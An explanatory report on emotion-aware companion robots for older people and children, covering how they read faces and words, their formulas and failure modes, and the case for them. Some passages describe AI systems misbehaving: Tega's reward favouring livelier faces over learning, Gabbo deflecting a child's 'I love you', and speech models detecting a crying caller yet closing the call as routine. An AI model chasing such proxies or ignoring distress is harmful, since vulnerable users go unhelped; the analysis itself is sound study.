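# Emotion-aware companion robots for older people and children: claimed benefits and the risks of misreading

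## What emotion-aware companion robots are and where they are used

Companion robots are physical machines that keep people company or engage them socially. They range from robot pets and talking toys to humanoids. Some estimate how a person feels from their face, voice or words, and change their behaviour to match. Companies sell these emotion-aware robots, and universities study them, chiefly for older people, including people with dementia, and for young children.

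Shenzhen Nursing Home, in southern China, has used robots since 2019. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article for the state newspaper Global Times, describes an elderly woman there telling a story from her younger days to Wukong, a small walking robot made by UBTECH. Wukong did not interrupt, and when she finished, it briefly summarized her feelings and offered a few words of comfort. She nodded and smiled.

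A robot could produce that scene by estimating the woman's feeling from her face and voice, by turning the words of a sad story into a sympathetic sentence, or by playing a stock line that suits most stories. An onlooker could not tell which of these methods the robot had used.

### Three abilities that marketing runs together

Emotion recognition is software that estimates a person's feelings from their face, voice, words, posture or body signals. Emotional adaptation means changing what the robot says or does based on that estimate, so errors in recognition carry over into the robot's response. Emotional expression is the robot's own display of feeling, such as a smile on a screen or a whimper. It does not require recognition, so a robot can look delighted to see someone without detecting that person's mood.

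A robot can also respond to who a person is without detecting how they feel. Europa Press' *Crean un 'conejo robótico' capaz de reconocer a personas por su voz* (2026) reports that Mía, a robot rabbit from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, identifies speakers by voice alone in trials at the city's day centres for older people with cognitive decline. Its developers want it to start calming behaviours when it recognises a user who tends to be restless. The person's identity would trigger these behaviours, so they would start even on a day when the person felt fine.

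Seven well-known machines sort as follows:

| Robot | Recognises a feeling | Displays a feeling | Adapts to the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARO | No | Yes, with eyes, head and limbs | No; it reacts to touch, light and sound |
| LOVOT | Unclear | Yes, with eyes and voice | Its maker says so |
| ElliQ | Partly, from words | Somewhat, with voice, light and movement | Yes, as one factor among several |
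| Pepper | Yes, according to its makers | Yes, with gestures and voice | Yes, according to descriptions of it |
| Ryan | Yes, from face and words | Yes, with an animated face | Yes |
| Tega | Yes, from the face | Yes, with an animated face | Yes |
| Gabbo | Only so far as words reveal it | In what it says | In its replies, unreliably |

PARO, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, is the clearest example of a robot that expresses emotion without detecting it. The University of Sheffield's *Paro seal* page describes it showing surprise, happiness or anger by blinking and by moving its head and limbs. The American distributor's leaflet, hosted by ITA Office, lists sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture. These let PARO tell petting from hitting, and it tries to repeat actions that led to petting. None of these sensors would detect a sad face. *Artificial Emotional Intelligence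 in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) states that PARO has no emotion perception.

It is harder to tell whether LOVOT, a warm, wheeled Japanese robot about the size of a toddler's torso, is emotion-aware. Its maker, Groove X, says on the LOVOT home page that it "will react to your moods". The site's technical page lists cameras, a microphone that finds the direction of a voice, a thermal camera and touch sensors all over the body. It also describes the eyes and synthesised voice in detail, but does not mention emotion recognition. The closest public description is Miura's account of the robot's unveiling, which says it attends to facial expressions, gestures and posture. Detecting a gesture is not the same as estimating a mood, so the public descriptions do not show that LOVOT can do what the home page promises.

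ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the company, explain in *Building a companion* that its designers deliberately gave it no face. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), also a mix of academics and company staff, write in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that the robot uses a camera and microphone to determine when to start a conversation. They list sentiment analysis, which scores words as positive or negative, among the inputs that shape its suggestions, along with the user's habits, preferences and the day's context. They do not describe the robot reading faces. The software is proprietary, so how much weight the sentiment score carries is not publicly known.

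Pepper is a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. SoftBank (2014) announced it as "the world's first personal robot that can read emotions", using facial expressions and tones of voice. A description that The Robot Report (2014) printed the same month instead listed expressions, body language and spoken words as the inputs, and named five feelings: joy, surprise, anger, doubt and sadness. The University of Sheffield's *Pepper* page lists the same feelings except doubt, and adds that the robot adapts its behaviour to them. All three sources describe what Pepper is meant to do, but none includes a test of it.

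The two research robots are better documented. Ryan, from DreamFace Technologies, is a talking robot with an animated face. Abdollahi and colleagues (2022), most of whom have posts at the company, built it for older people with depression or mild dementia. A camera follows the user's expression, and other software scores the user's words. Ryan uses both to choose its replies, and it smiles when the user smiles. For comparison, the team also built a version without facial expressions, whose scripted dialogue ignores the user's state.

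Tega, a furry robot from the MIT Media Lab, played a Spanish vocabulary game with preschool children. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues used facial analysis to measure each child's valence (how positive or negative the child's emotions seemed) and engagement (how involved the child was). The robot learned from this how to encourage each child. The researchers tested the robot with 34 children over two months.

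Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive, is a newer type of companion that contains a voice-activated chatbot from OpenAI, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*. Such a chatbot can respond to a feeling that a child puts into words, if the microphone and speech recognition capture those words correctly, but it gets very little information from a child who goes quiet.

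### Valence, arousal and misreading

Before software can estimate feelings, its designers must decide how to represent them. They can use named categories, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, or dimensions. The textbook *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) covers both approaches, including the common two-dimensional model of valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Excitement and contentment both have positive valence, but excitement has higher arousal. Panic and gloom differ in the same way, though both have negative valence.

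Ryan estimates only valence, on a scale from −1 to +1. This simplification is sensible for a small study, but it is a limitation in dementia care because an agitated resident and an apathetic one may both score as negative, even though one needs calming and the other needs rousing.

A misreading is an estimate that does not match what the person feels. The robot may miss distress, detect distress where there is none, or detect an emotion but identify it as the wrong one.

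A robot can miss distress because the person hides it or because the robot mishears them. Abdollahi and colleagues imagine a nursing-home resident, Katie, who says she is fine while looking sad. A robot that relied on her words alone would accept her answer. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old telling the toy Gabbo "I'm sad" during a play session. The toy misheard, said it was a "happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next.

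Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a blink, a yawn or a hand over the face can throw off a robot's estimate of emotion. A robot that acted on one bad frame might mistake tiredness for distress and start consoling the person. A system that measures only valence, meaning how positive or negative a feeling is, cannot detect when it has confused anger with sadness, since both are negative.

Some failures that look like misreadings have other causes. When a five-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I love you", it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The reply was useless to the child, but the toy may have recognized the words correctly, and better emotion recognition would not obviously have produced a better reply.

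### From *Affective Computing* to language models

The field takes its name from Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* (1997). Picard, of MIT, argued that designers should build emotion into machines and that true intelligence might be impossible without it. The first companion robots reached care homes before this idea had matured. PARO, which has been used in Japan and Europe since 2003, relies on touch sensors and its appeal to users.

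Companion robots began to include emotion recognition about a decade later. Pepper's makers announced it in June 2014 and set a base price of 198,000 yen for its Japanese launch the following February. Tega's face-reading software came from Affectiva, a company that grew out of Picard's work. Older people with mild depression and cognitive impairment used a prototype of Ryan in 2016. LOVOT went on sale in 2019, and ElliQ followed in 2022 after trials with about 200 users.

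Language models have since changed what these machines can say. Wessling (2025) reports in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* that ElliQ began with older language-processing software and now uses a large language model for open-ended conversation in certain areas. This change makes the three abilities harder to distinguish. Ryan's software scores the user's feeling, and a researcher can check that score against the user, but a language model can reply sympathetically to the user's words without producing a separate estimate that anyone could check.

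### Where the robots are in 2026

ElliQ's spread is the best documented. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Wessling in September 2025 that it was in "thousands of homes". Buyers pay a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but many users pay nothing. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* lists public agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington State among those that give it away in pilot projects. Washington has gone furthest by covering ElliQ through Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. In 2026 the state's programme began paying for it as part of home care for eligible members, with no cap on numbers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*.

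In China, nursing homes in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen have begun to introduce various robots. A vice president of UBTECH told Li and colleagues that the company had more than 10,000 pre-orders for its new U1 series of lifelike humanoids, but an analyst in the same article described large-scale use as still at the development stage. Ryan is rarer still. In 2024, the founder of DreamFace Technologies, which makes Ryan, hoped to have more than 100 in assisted-living communities by 2027, according to Easterseals Tech's *Ryan, the social robot from DreamFace Technologies* (2024). Both figures come from people who run the companies that make the robots.

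Children mostly encounter these robots as toys. Dezeen, a design magazine, calls conversational companions for young children "a burgeoning industry" and mentions chatbot-powered Barbies and soft toys from Curio and Bondu. An AI toy called Gabbo costs about £80, according to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026). Some schools also keep robots. Sliwa's *Robot Healing* describes a school where pupils take turns looking after LOVOTs.

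The market for these robots is still small. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the closest thing many older Americans have to a caregiving robot, apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, is a smart speaker.

### Why dementia and early childhood are special cases

Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State who can mow his own lawn, has lived with an ElliQ companion robot for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "you feel like a dummy at first talking to this thing", and he sometimes orders it to leave him alone for a while. He knows ElliQ is a robot and can overrule it, so if it misread him as lonely when he was only busy, he would tell it.

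A person with dementia may have none of those protections. Brian Marquis, the 59-year-old husband in the Associated Press story, has dementia and a brain injury, and a wheeled robot prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. The robot isn't said to read his feelings, but his case shows how much a dependent person can come to rely on a machine in daily life. People with dementia may also be less able to shrug off a wrong response. JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, a profile of PARO's maker, warns that many people with dementia cannot fully control their emotions, and that a crying PARO might make an agitated patient worse.

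Users need to understand that a companion robot is a machine, and to remember it. Berlinger and colleagues write that ElliQ reminds users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion, but a reminder helps only if the user can remember it. Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for isolated people living at home, whereas PARO's designers had dementia in mind. However, AARP describes an ElliQ user with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who received her robot from Maryland's Commission on Aging.

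Children under about six may not yet understand what the talking toy Gabbo is. Most will work it out in time, whereas a person with advancing dementia is likely to lose that understanding, but at three or four a child is in a similar position. The Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children with the toy, and some hugged it, kissed it and said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might just be imagination. That is a fair caution, since children also kiss teddy bears, but Gabbo answers them. Several children became visibly frustrated when it talked over them or mistook a parent's voice for theirs, and a three-year-old has few ways to correct a speech recogniser. Goodacre was more worried that children may start taking their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult, and will get comfort from neither if the toy misreads those feelings.

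## How a robot turns a face and words into a response

Ryan and Tega, the two research robots described above, use an older design. Both score the user's feelings numerically, and their developers published the formulas that turn those scores into behaviour. Ryan applies the same rules to everyone, while Tega adjusts its rules to each child. Newer robots built on language models often respond without calculating such scores.

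### Ryan's fixed rules

Ryan's camera takes ten pictures a second. Software looks for a face in each picture, crops it to 64 by 64 pixels and passes it to a neural network, which estimates the probability that the expression is negative, neutral or positive. The picture then gets a score of −1, 0 or +1. Abdollahi and colleagues trained the network on AffectNet, a collection of more than 320,000 labelled face photographs, and then adjusted it with 44,000 pictures of people over 50, because Ryan's users would be older.

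One frame is a poor guide to a mood, so Ryan averages the last 30, which cover three seconds. Recent frames count for more. The oldest has a weight of 1/465, the next 2/465, and so on up to 30/465 for the newest. (The numbers from 1 to 30 add up to 465, so the weights add up to one.) If v_i is the score of frame i, then:

w_i = i/465

face score = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_30·v_30

Ryan treats a face score below −0.1 as negative, one above +0.1 as positive and anything between as neutral. It smiles back at a positive face and responds to a negative one with a compassionate expression.

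If a user has looked neutral for three seconds except for one negative frame at the very end, the face score is −30/465, or −0.065, and Ryan's expression stays neutral. The team wanted this protection against blinks. With two negative frames at the end, the score is −(29 + 30)/465, or −0.127, which is past the threshold, so a scowl lasting only 0.2 seconds changes Ryan's expression. If the user's face then relaxes at once, the two frames get lower weights as new frames arrive, and the score returns to the neutral band after seven more frames. Ryan looks compassionate for about 0.7 seconds in the meantime.

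That mistake is fairly harmless, but it shows how little the averaging filters out. A yawn lasts much longer than two frames, so if the network labels it negative, Ryan will respond to it. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would require a scowl to last four frames, but Ryan would then miss fainter signs of distress. The team set the thresholds by experiment, and any setting has this trade-off.

Ryan handles words separately. Speech recognition turns them into text, and CoreNLP, a language toolkit from Stanford University, scores its sentiment from −1 to +1. The sentiment tool learned from 11,855 sentences in film reviews, where praise usually expresses a positive feeling. But a widow who says that her husband played the piano beautifully may be close to tears, and a tool trained on reviews would probably score her sentence as positive.

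Finally, Ryan averages the two scores with equal weight:

final score = 0.5 × word score + 0.5 × face score

Ryan uses the final score to choose a reply from a script of 2,342 questions and answers on 12 topics. If Ryan asks how playing cards makes a user feel, it responds to a negative score with "I'm sorry to hear that!" and to a neutral one with "What makes you feel this way?" If the score is positive, Ryan says the user seemed content and asks whether they prefer playing alone or with friends.

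### What an average hides

After a conversation about food, the robot in the Ryan trial asked a 91-year-old man how he had found it. "I had fun," he said. His face scored −0.37 and his words +0.75, which averaged to a final score of +0.19. This version of Ryan ignored feelings, so it logged the score without using it. The emotion-aware version would have used the score to choose what to say next.

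He may have been bored and polite. He may have enjoyed himself, but the network misclassified his resting face as gloomy. Or he may have enjoyed the conversation and felt sad about something else. These possibilities call for different replies, but the average is +0.19 in every case. It would also be +0.19 for a man whose face and words were both mildly cheerful, and a robot would have no reason to ask him anything further.

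Changing the weights would not help much. The team chose equal weights after laboratory tests and wrote that finding the right balance would take more experiments. If Ryan gave the face twice the weight of the words, the man's score would be almost zero, and at four times the weight it would be −0.15. So the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with him, can make his recorded mood positive, neutral or negative.

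The formulas also create a second problem, which the paper does not discuss. Ryan's expression depends on the face score alone, but its reply depends on the average, so the two can conflict. With a face score of −0.37, the emotion-aware Ryan would have looked compassionate while saying something cheerful, if the cut-offs for replies resemble those for faces.

In the paper's imagined scenario, the robot responds to Katie, the resident who hides her sadness, by asking, "Are you sure? But you're not smiling." To do that, a robot has to compare what she says with her expression before it merges the two signals. The gap between the man's scores was 1.12 out of a possible 2, and a simple rule could have triggered a question at a gap that size. Ryan's published formula has no comparison step, so the real robot would probably have accepted Katie's answer.

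A later paper, *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026), addresses the same problem in speech. It gives the example of a speaker who says "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice, which systems that rely on the transcript tend to label as happy. The proposed method processes tone and meaning along separate paths, checks whether they conflict, and then uses each path's confidence to help choose a label.

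### How Tega learns from each child

Tega's designers gave the robot a starting set of behaviors and a way to score the results, then let it adjust, because they did not want to specify in advance how it should respond to every child.

A phone beside the robot ran Affectiva's face-reading software, Affdex, which produced a valence score from −100 to 100 and an engagement score from 0 to 100. Gordon and colleagues sorted valence into three bands and engagement into two. They combined these with whether the child had touched the tablet in the previous five seconds and whether the child's last answer was right, giving 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible states.

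Each time the child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose one of seven actions. Six of them expressed a mood. While the child was helping to pack for a trip to Spain, for example, Tega could act excited ("Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!"), frustrated ("I can't decide what to pack next!") or sleepy, with a yawn and "I'm tired." The seventh was to do nothing, since leaving a child alone is sometimes the best support. At first Tega mostly mirrored the child's mood, favouring negative moods when the child was wrong or off-task.

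It then learned by a standard method, SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action. Tega keeps a table with an entry for each of the 168 pairings of state and action. An entry estimates how well that action turns out in that state. After acting, the robot looks at the reward it received and at the table's estimate for its next move, and shifts the old entry part of the way towards their sum. The usual formula is:

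new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the entry for action a in state s, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the entry. Tega's α was 0.5 in the first session and fell to 0.1 by the fifth. If future rewards are ignored, an entry of 50 followed by a reward of 90 would rise to 70 in the first session but only to 54 in the fifth.

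Tega sometimes picked an action at random, because always taking the one that looked best would have kept it from discovering a better one. It did so for three-quarters of its choices in the first session, half in the second and a quarter from the third onwards. Even in the last session, it chose about one response in four without using anything it had learned about the child.

### What the reward pays for

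The formula for the reward decides what Tega learns to do:

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The result runs from 0 to 100, and a point of engagement adds three times as much as a point of valence. Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* (2017) defines engagement, which it also calls "Expressiveness", as facial muscle activation. The engagement score is a weighted sum of movements such as smiling, raising or furrowing the brow, wrinkling the nose and opening the mouth. A child who sits still and thinks hard about a Spanish word makes few of these movements, so the child can be involved in the game and still get a low engagement score.

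The following scores are invented, but they show what the formula does with three kinds of child:

| Child | Valence | Engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and animated | +80 | 80 | 84 |
| Quietly concentrating | 0 | 10 | 26 |
| Openly upset | −60 | 70 | 50 |

Tega keeps a separate table for each child and does not compare them, so the quiet child's low score is not a problem in itself. The problem is what the formula counts as an improvement. A joke that breaks the child's concentration and produces a grin could raise the reward from 26 to 84, and an action that visibly upsets the child could raise it to 50. The formula does not reward learning Spanish. The robot can also do nothing, but it will learn to choose that option more often only if leaving children alone makes their faces livelier.

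Tega also learned almost nothing about responding to unhappy children, so it finished the study with roughly the responses its programmers had given it. The entries for negative valence barely changed because, according to the team, the robot never sensed a child in a continuous negative state. The children may have been enjoying themselves, or the software may have missed sad children who looked down or turned away, since it sent data only when it detected a face. Tega's responses in general were still changing after seven sessions.

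### The 2019 version

Park, Grover and colleagues changed the reward in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019). Tega used the new reward to learn which of 81 storybooks to choose, rather than varying its moods with the child's feelings as before. It told a picture-book story to a child aged four to six, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell it.

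The team recorded facial arousal, a measure of facial muscle activity like Affectiva's engagement score. They had found that young children differ widely in how much their faces move, so they placed each reading in one of four bands based on that child's own range in the first session. They then defined 20 states by combining the band with whether the child answered the robot's question, whether the child needed prompting, and how long the answer was.

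The reward was the average of an engagement score and a learning score. The engagement score was 25 × n when the child answered and 25 × (n − 5) when the child did not, where n is the arousal band, from 1 for the stillest to 4 for the liveliest. The learning score ranged from −100, if the child's retelling echoed none of the robot's phrases, to +100, if it included a phrase with an unfamiliar word and grammar at or above the child's level. The reward was therefore 62.5 (the average of 25 and 100) when a child in the lowest arousal band answered and picked up such a phrase, and −62.5 (the average of −25 and −100) when a child in the highest band neither answered nor repeated any phrase.

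This deals with most of the unfairness in the 2016 formula, though a livelier face still raises the score among children who answer. A misreading also matters less, because a child whose face the software gets wrong may hear a story that is too easy or too hard, which is less jarring than a robot that yawns at the wrong moment. But arousal alone doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant, so the software could put a frightened child and a delighted one in the same band.

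The 2019 robot used Q-learning, which is similar to SARSA but updates each table entry using the best next action in the table, even if the robot doesn't take it. The robot had to learn values for 120 state-action pairs, and it encountered each pair fewer than four times per child on average. Its choices had not settled after eight sessions. When a robot learns from a single child, it gets fewer examples of each situation the more finely it distinguishes between them.

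### Robots built on language and speech models

A language model works by continuing text. If a developer instructs it to be a kind companion and the user says "I'm sad", it will write something consoling, because people tend to answer sadness that way in its training text. It can do this without assigning the speaker a score or a label. It can also go well beyond Ryan's script, and might respond to the grief in the widow's remark about the piano if she had mentioned her husband's death earlier.

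The model can only draw inferences from the input it receives. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models* (Fu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual chain, in which one program transcribes the speech, a second writes a reply and a third reads it aloud. The transcript leaves out a trembling voice, so the second program can't respond to it.

Some developers supply the missing visual information as text. *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) argues that robots with language models still lack the visual side of conversation, and that vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could provide it. In *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), a vision-language model describes the scene in front of a Pepper robot, and a language model from Mistral conducts the conversation. The description can include details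 that emotion labels don't cover, such as a person clutching a photograph. But it can also leave out a wince, and generating it may delay the reply.

Others keep the classifier and pass its results to the language model. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) does this with a robot called Misty. The prompt contains the speaker's words, scores for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person seems), and an emotion label from the face. It also includes the robot's own emotional state as a listener and an instruction to give one supportive reply of no more than 15 words. With this design, the model would receive the 91-year-old's "I had fun" together with his negative face score, and could respond to the mismatch. But it would also receive any wrong label, along with an instruction to take the labels into account.

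The third approach uses no transcript. Fu and colleagues connected Blossom, a soft robot, to GPT-4o-realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces sound directly. Eleven university students talked to it for about 15 minutes each. Their average rating was 5.82 out of 7 for whether the content of its replies was adaptive, but 4.82 for whether its voice adapted to their tone and emotion, which was not reliably different from neutral. One student said, "I felt like it heard me, but I didn't feel understood."

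The students also gave Blossom 5.82 for active listening. It nodded while they talked because they were holding down a mouse button. It would have nodded the same way whatever they said, since it was expressing emotion without recognizing theirs.

Commercial speech models now offer emotional adaptation as a setting. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers using its Gemini models, describes an "affective dialog" option that adapts the style of a reply to the speaker's expression and tone. Developers can turn it on with one line of code, but the guide does not describe any score they could compare with what the user felt.

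### Hearing distress and ignoring it

A model that receives the sound of a voice may not use it in its response. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four live speech systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one test, each system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller cried while insisting that everything was fine. All four systems ended the call as routine in all five runs, as they did when the caller was calm.

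The researchers then played the systems the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed. Three of the four reliably detected distress in the crying version. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, detected it in all 20 runs with the crying voice and in none with the calm one. These systems could detect the distress, but that did not change how they handled the call. Instructing them to pay attention to how the caller sounded made them mention the distress more often, but they still closed the call in all but one run.

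The test used synthetic voices and few runs, and a dispatcher's call differs from a chat with a companion. Google has since replaced the Gemini model tested as its recommended option. Still, Katie's case has the same structure as the dispatcher's call, and other work has had similar results. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) found that the models it tested judged emotion mainly from the words when words and tone conflicted. One explanation that Bartelds and colleagues report is that many speech models were developed from text models and still favor text. Another is that the part that processes sound loses vocal detail before the language part can use it.

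### Where errors enter

An error can enter when a robot hears the user, finds the face, labels the feeling, combines the signals or chooses a reply.

Errors can start in speech recognition, before any emotion software runs. Ryan's speech recognition treated a long pause as the end of a sentence, so the robot interrupted older people, who often speak slowly and pause. One 93-year-old participant asked for a chance to finish what she was saying. Interrupting can also make the robot misjudge the speaker's feelings. If someone says "I had a lovely time" and pauses before adding "until my son had to leave", Ryan scores only the first half. Google's system lets developers adjust how readily it decides that a person has stopped talking. Blossom avoided the problem by having students hold the mouse button while they spoke, but a person with dementia might not remember to do that.

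In 2016, Tega did not need to understand speech, because children answered by touching the tablet, but it did need to see their faces. If the software lost the child's face, it got no new reading of the child's feelings, and it could not interpret the child's turning away as a sign of anything. An expression lasting a fifth of a second is long enough to change Ryan's face, but Google's system would miss it about four times out of five because it accepts at most one video frame a second.

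Labels reflect the habits of the people and texts they came from. AffectNet's labels record what annotators thought a face expressed, which may differ from what the person in the photograph felt. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

Combining signals can be a problem even in newer systems. *Integrating emotional intelligence, memory architecture, and gestures* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot tutor built around Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta that also accepts images, and tested with college students. To measure emotional engagement, the researchers used face-reading software to find the percentage of positive expressions, subtracted the percentage of frustrated ones, and rescaled the result from 0 to 1. A student who shows no expression scores 0.5, the same as one who smiles for half the lesson and scowls for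 the other half. The researchers combined this score with the students' own ratings, which gives some protection against a misread face.

The reply can be wrong even when every earlier step is correct, as the dispatcher test showed. It can also be based on a poor proxy for feeling, such as whether a student answered correctly. In the quiz, the tutor raised a thumb for a correct answer and nodded gently with a hand near its chest for a wrong one. A student who answered wrongly but did not care about the quiz would still have received the sympathetic gesture.

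Designers can limit bad replies by restricting what the model can do. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot whose language model can choose only from a limited set of actions, while a separate vision-language model detects falls and can override it in an emergency. The robot does not monitor for sadness, but a designer could add a separate monitor for distress in the same way, so that signs of distress are not missed during a pleasant conversation.

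Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time. Real robots may do better if a clear face makes up for a misheard word, or worse if a user mumbles and looks away, causing several failures at once.

The designs also differ in how easily developers can find the cause of an error. Ryan logs the words it recognised, the face score, the word score and the average, so developers can see which one was wrong. A live speech system may leave only a transcript. In the dispatcher test, the transcript shows only a caller saying that everything is fine and a dispatcher politely ending the call.

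## The case for robots that respond to feelings

Cynthia Breazeal, whose group at MIT built Tega, and Mohammad Mahoor, the University of Denver engineer who created Ryan, both base their case for companion robots on a shortage of people, as do the public bodies that buy the robots. Few supporters think a machine is better company than a person. Supporters also argue that people keep using a robot that responds to them, that a robot can notice distress when nobody else is around, and that some people find it easier to confide in a machine. Not all of these arguments depend on the robot recognising feelings, so evidence that recognition works badly would weaken some far more than others.

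### Too few people to go round

*Designing social robots for older adults* (Breazeal, Ostrowski and colleagues) calls the projected shortage of trained care staff critical and cites research linking chronic loneliness to illness and early death. The United States could soon be 450,000 caregivers short, according to Fortune (2022). NYC Aging (2025) surveyed nearly 9,000 older adults and caregivers in New York City. Of the older adults, 17% reported high levels of loneliness and 22% wanted more chances to socialise.

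Some governments have concluded that robots should fill part of the gap. In 2022 New York State bought 834 ElliQ robots for older people whom local agencies had identified as needing help. Greg Olsen, the head of the state's Office for the Aging, thinks the robots could reduce illnesses caused by loneliness, such as heart disease and cognitive decline. Fortune puts the cost of these illnesses to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, at $6.7 billion a year.

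In May 2025 China's industry and civil affairs ministries (工业和信息化部、民政部) invited robot makers and care providers to run joint trials, partly to make up for staff shortages. Their notice, *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, lists emotional companionship as a separate use and describes robots that understand dialects, chat, and help older people reminisce and video-call their children. Makers must try each home robot in at least 200 households for at least six months. Applicants are asked for numerical targets for user satisfaction and breakdowns, among other things, but not for loneliness, so a robot could meet its targets without making anyone less lonely.

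The shortage is easy to accept, but it is harder to accept that a robot makes up part of it. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) describes loneliness as a feeling that one's relationships are insufficient. A person can feel it in a crowded care home. Its writers, two Cardiff University researchers, doubt that a robot will relieve loneliness just by being there.

The argument also depends on care homes using the robot to supplement their staff. In CPR News' *Can a social robot named Ryan help older people feel less lonely?* (2025), Sarah Schoeder, a former nurse who directs wellness programmes at a retirement community in Colorado, says that Ryan doesn't replace her and helps her do her job better. That would no longer be true if her employer used Ryan to justify hiring fewer people.

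Nothing so far requires emotion recognition. PARO keeps people company too, and it cannot tell whether they are sad.

### Staying with a robot that responds

Breazeal, in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, argued early on that social and emotional intelligence would be fundamental to robots for ordinary people. The reasoning is that a companion can relieve loneliness or teach vocabulary only if the person keeps using it, and people grow close to someone who seems to respond to them. Breazeal and colleagues think a robot can create the same closeness through eye contact, posture and mirrored expressions, if it times them to what the person is doing. If so, people should use a robot that responds to feelings for longer and benefit more from it.

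They cite a six-week study in which people with a robot weight-management coach at home stayed more engaged and trusted it more than people with a computer version. In their own research, some older adults lived for a month with either an Amazon smart speaker or Jibo, a tabletop robot with a screen for a face. Participants engaged more with Jibo, and sustained use depended mainly on social exchanges such as greetings and small talk. Some took the robot to birthday parties.

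These comparisons suggest that a robot's body and manner matter, but they do not isolate the effect of emotional adaptation. Jibo could move expressively, turn towards people and start conversations, which would make it better company than a speaker even if it could not detect how anyone felt. Laban, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing*, agree that lasting benefit often takes repeated contact, but conclude that adaptation is not always necessary because people readily attribute a mind and social qualities to a robot.

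The argument therefore depends on showing that people stay longer, and fare better, with a robot that responds to their feelings than with an equally lively one that does not. Controlled trials can test this, but they have to measure more than how long people stay, because participants in earlier studies by Laban and colleagues missed the robot afterwards, and some were sad to stop. A maker might count that attachment as engagement, but the researchers treat it as a possible sign of dependence.

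A correct reading can also lead to an unwelcome response. The older adults in Breazeal's research disliked basic suggestions such as taking a nap, which offended their sense of independence, so a robot that correctly saw tiredness in someone's face and recommended a nap could annoy them. Jojanna Varga, a resident at the Colorado community, had a more basic complaint. She told CPR News that Ryan was so slow it answered her first question after she had started on the second. A faster reply would probably help her more than a more sympathetic one.

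Supporters make the same argument about children's learning. Asian Robotics Review presents Tega's personalised responses as a way to improve each child's progress. A robot can amuse a four-year-old without teaching anything, so engagement has to lead to the child learning words or telling stories.

### Noticing distress between visits

Abdollahi and colleagues imagine a resident named Katie, whose nurse can check on her for only a few minutes a day because dozens of other residents also need care. Even if a nurse spent an entire eight-hour shift visiting 30 residents, each would get only 16 minutes. A robot would be in Katie's room for the rest of the day. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that it could also track how long she had been in her room, as a clue that she had seen nobody.

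Supporters describe similar scenes with real robots. According to XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026), a loud bang startled a resident of a Shenzhen nursing home. An'an, a robot panda cub that the university developed with a company, turned towards her and asked whether the noise had frightened her. She patted it and smiled. Fortune (2023) reported that when a widow in New York State named Elicati fell in her television room and called out, her ElliQ robot heard her and phoned a neighbour, then her daughter.

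Neither scene requires a robot to detect a hidden feeling. Elicati called for help, and An'an could have asked its question because of the noise alone. Katie's case is much harder because she says she is fine. The Chinese ministries' notice goes further and proposes screening people for dementia using emotion in the voice, along with eye movements, language and daily routines.

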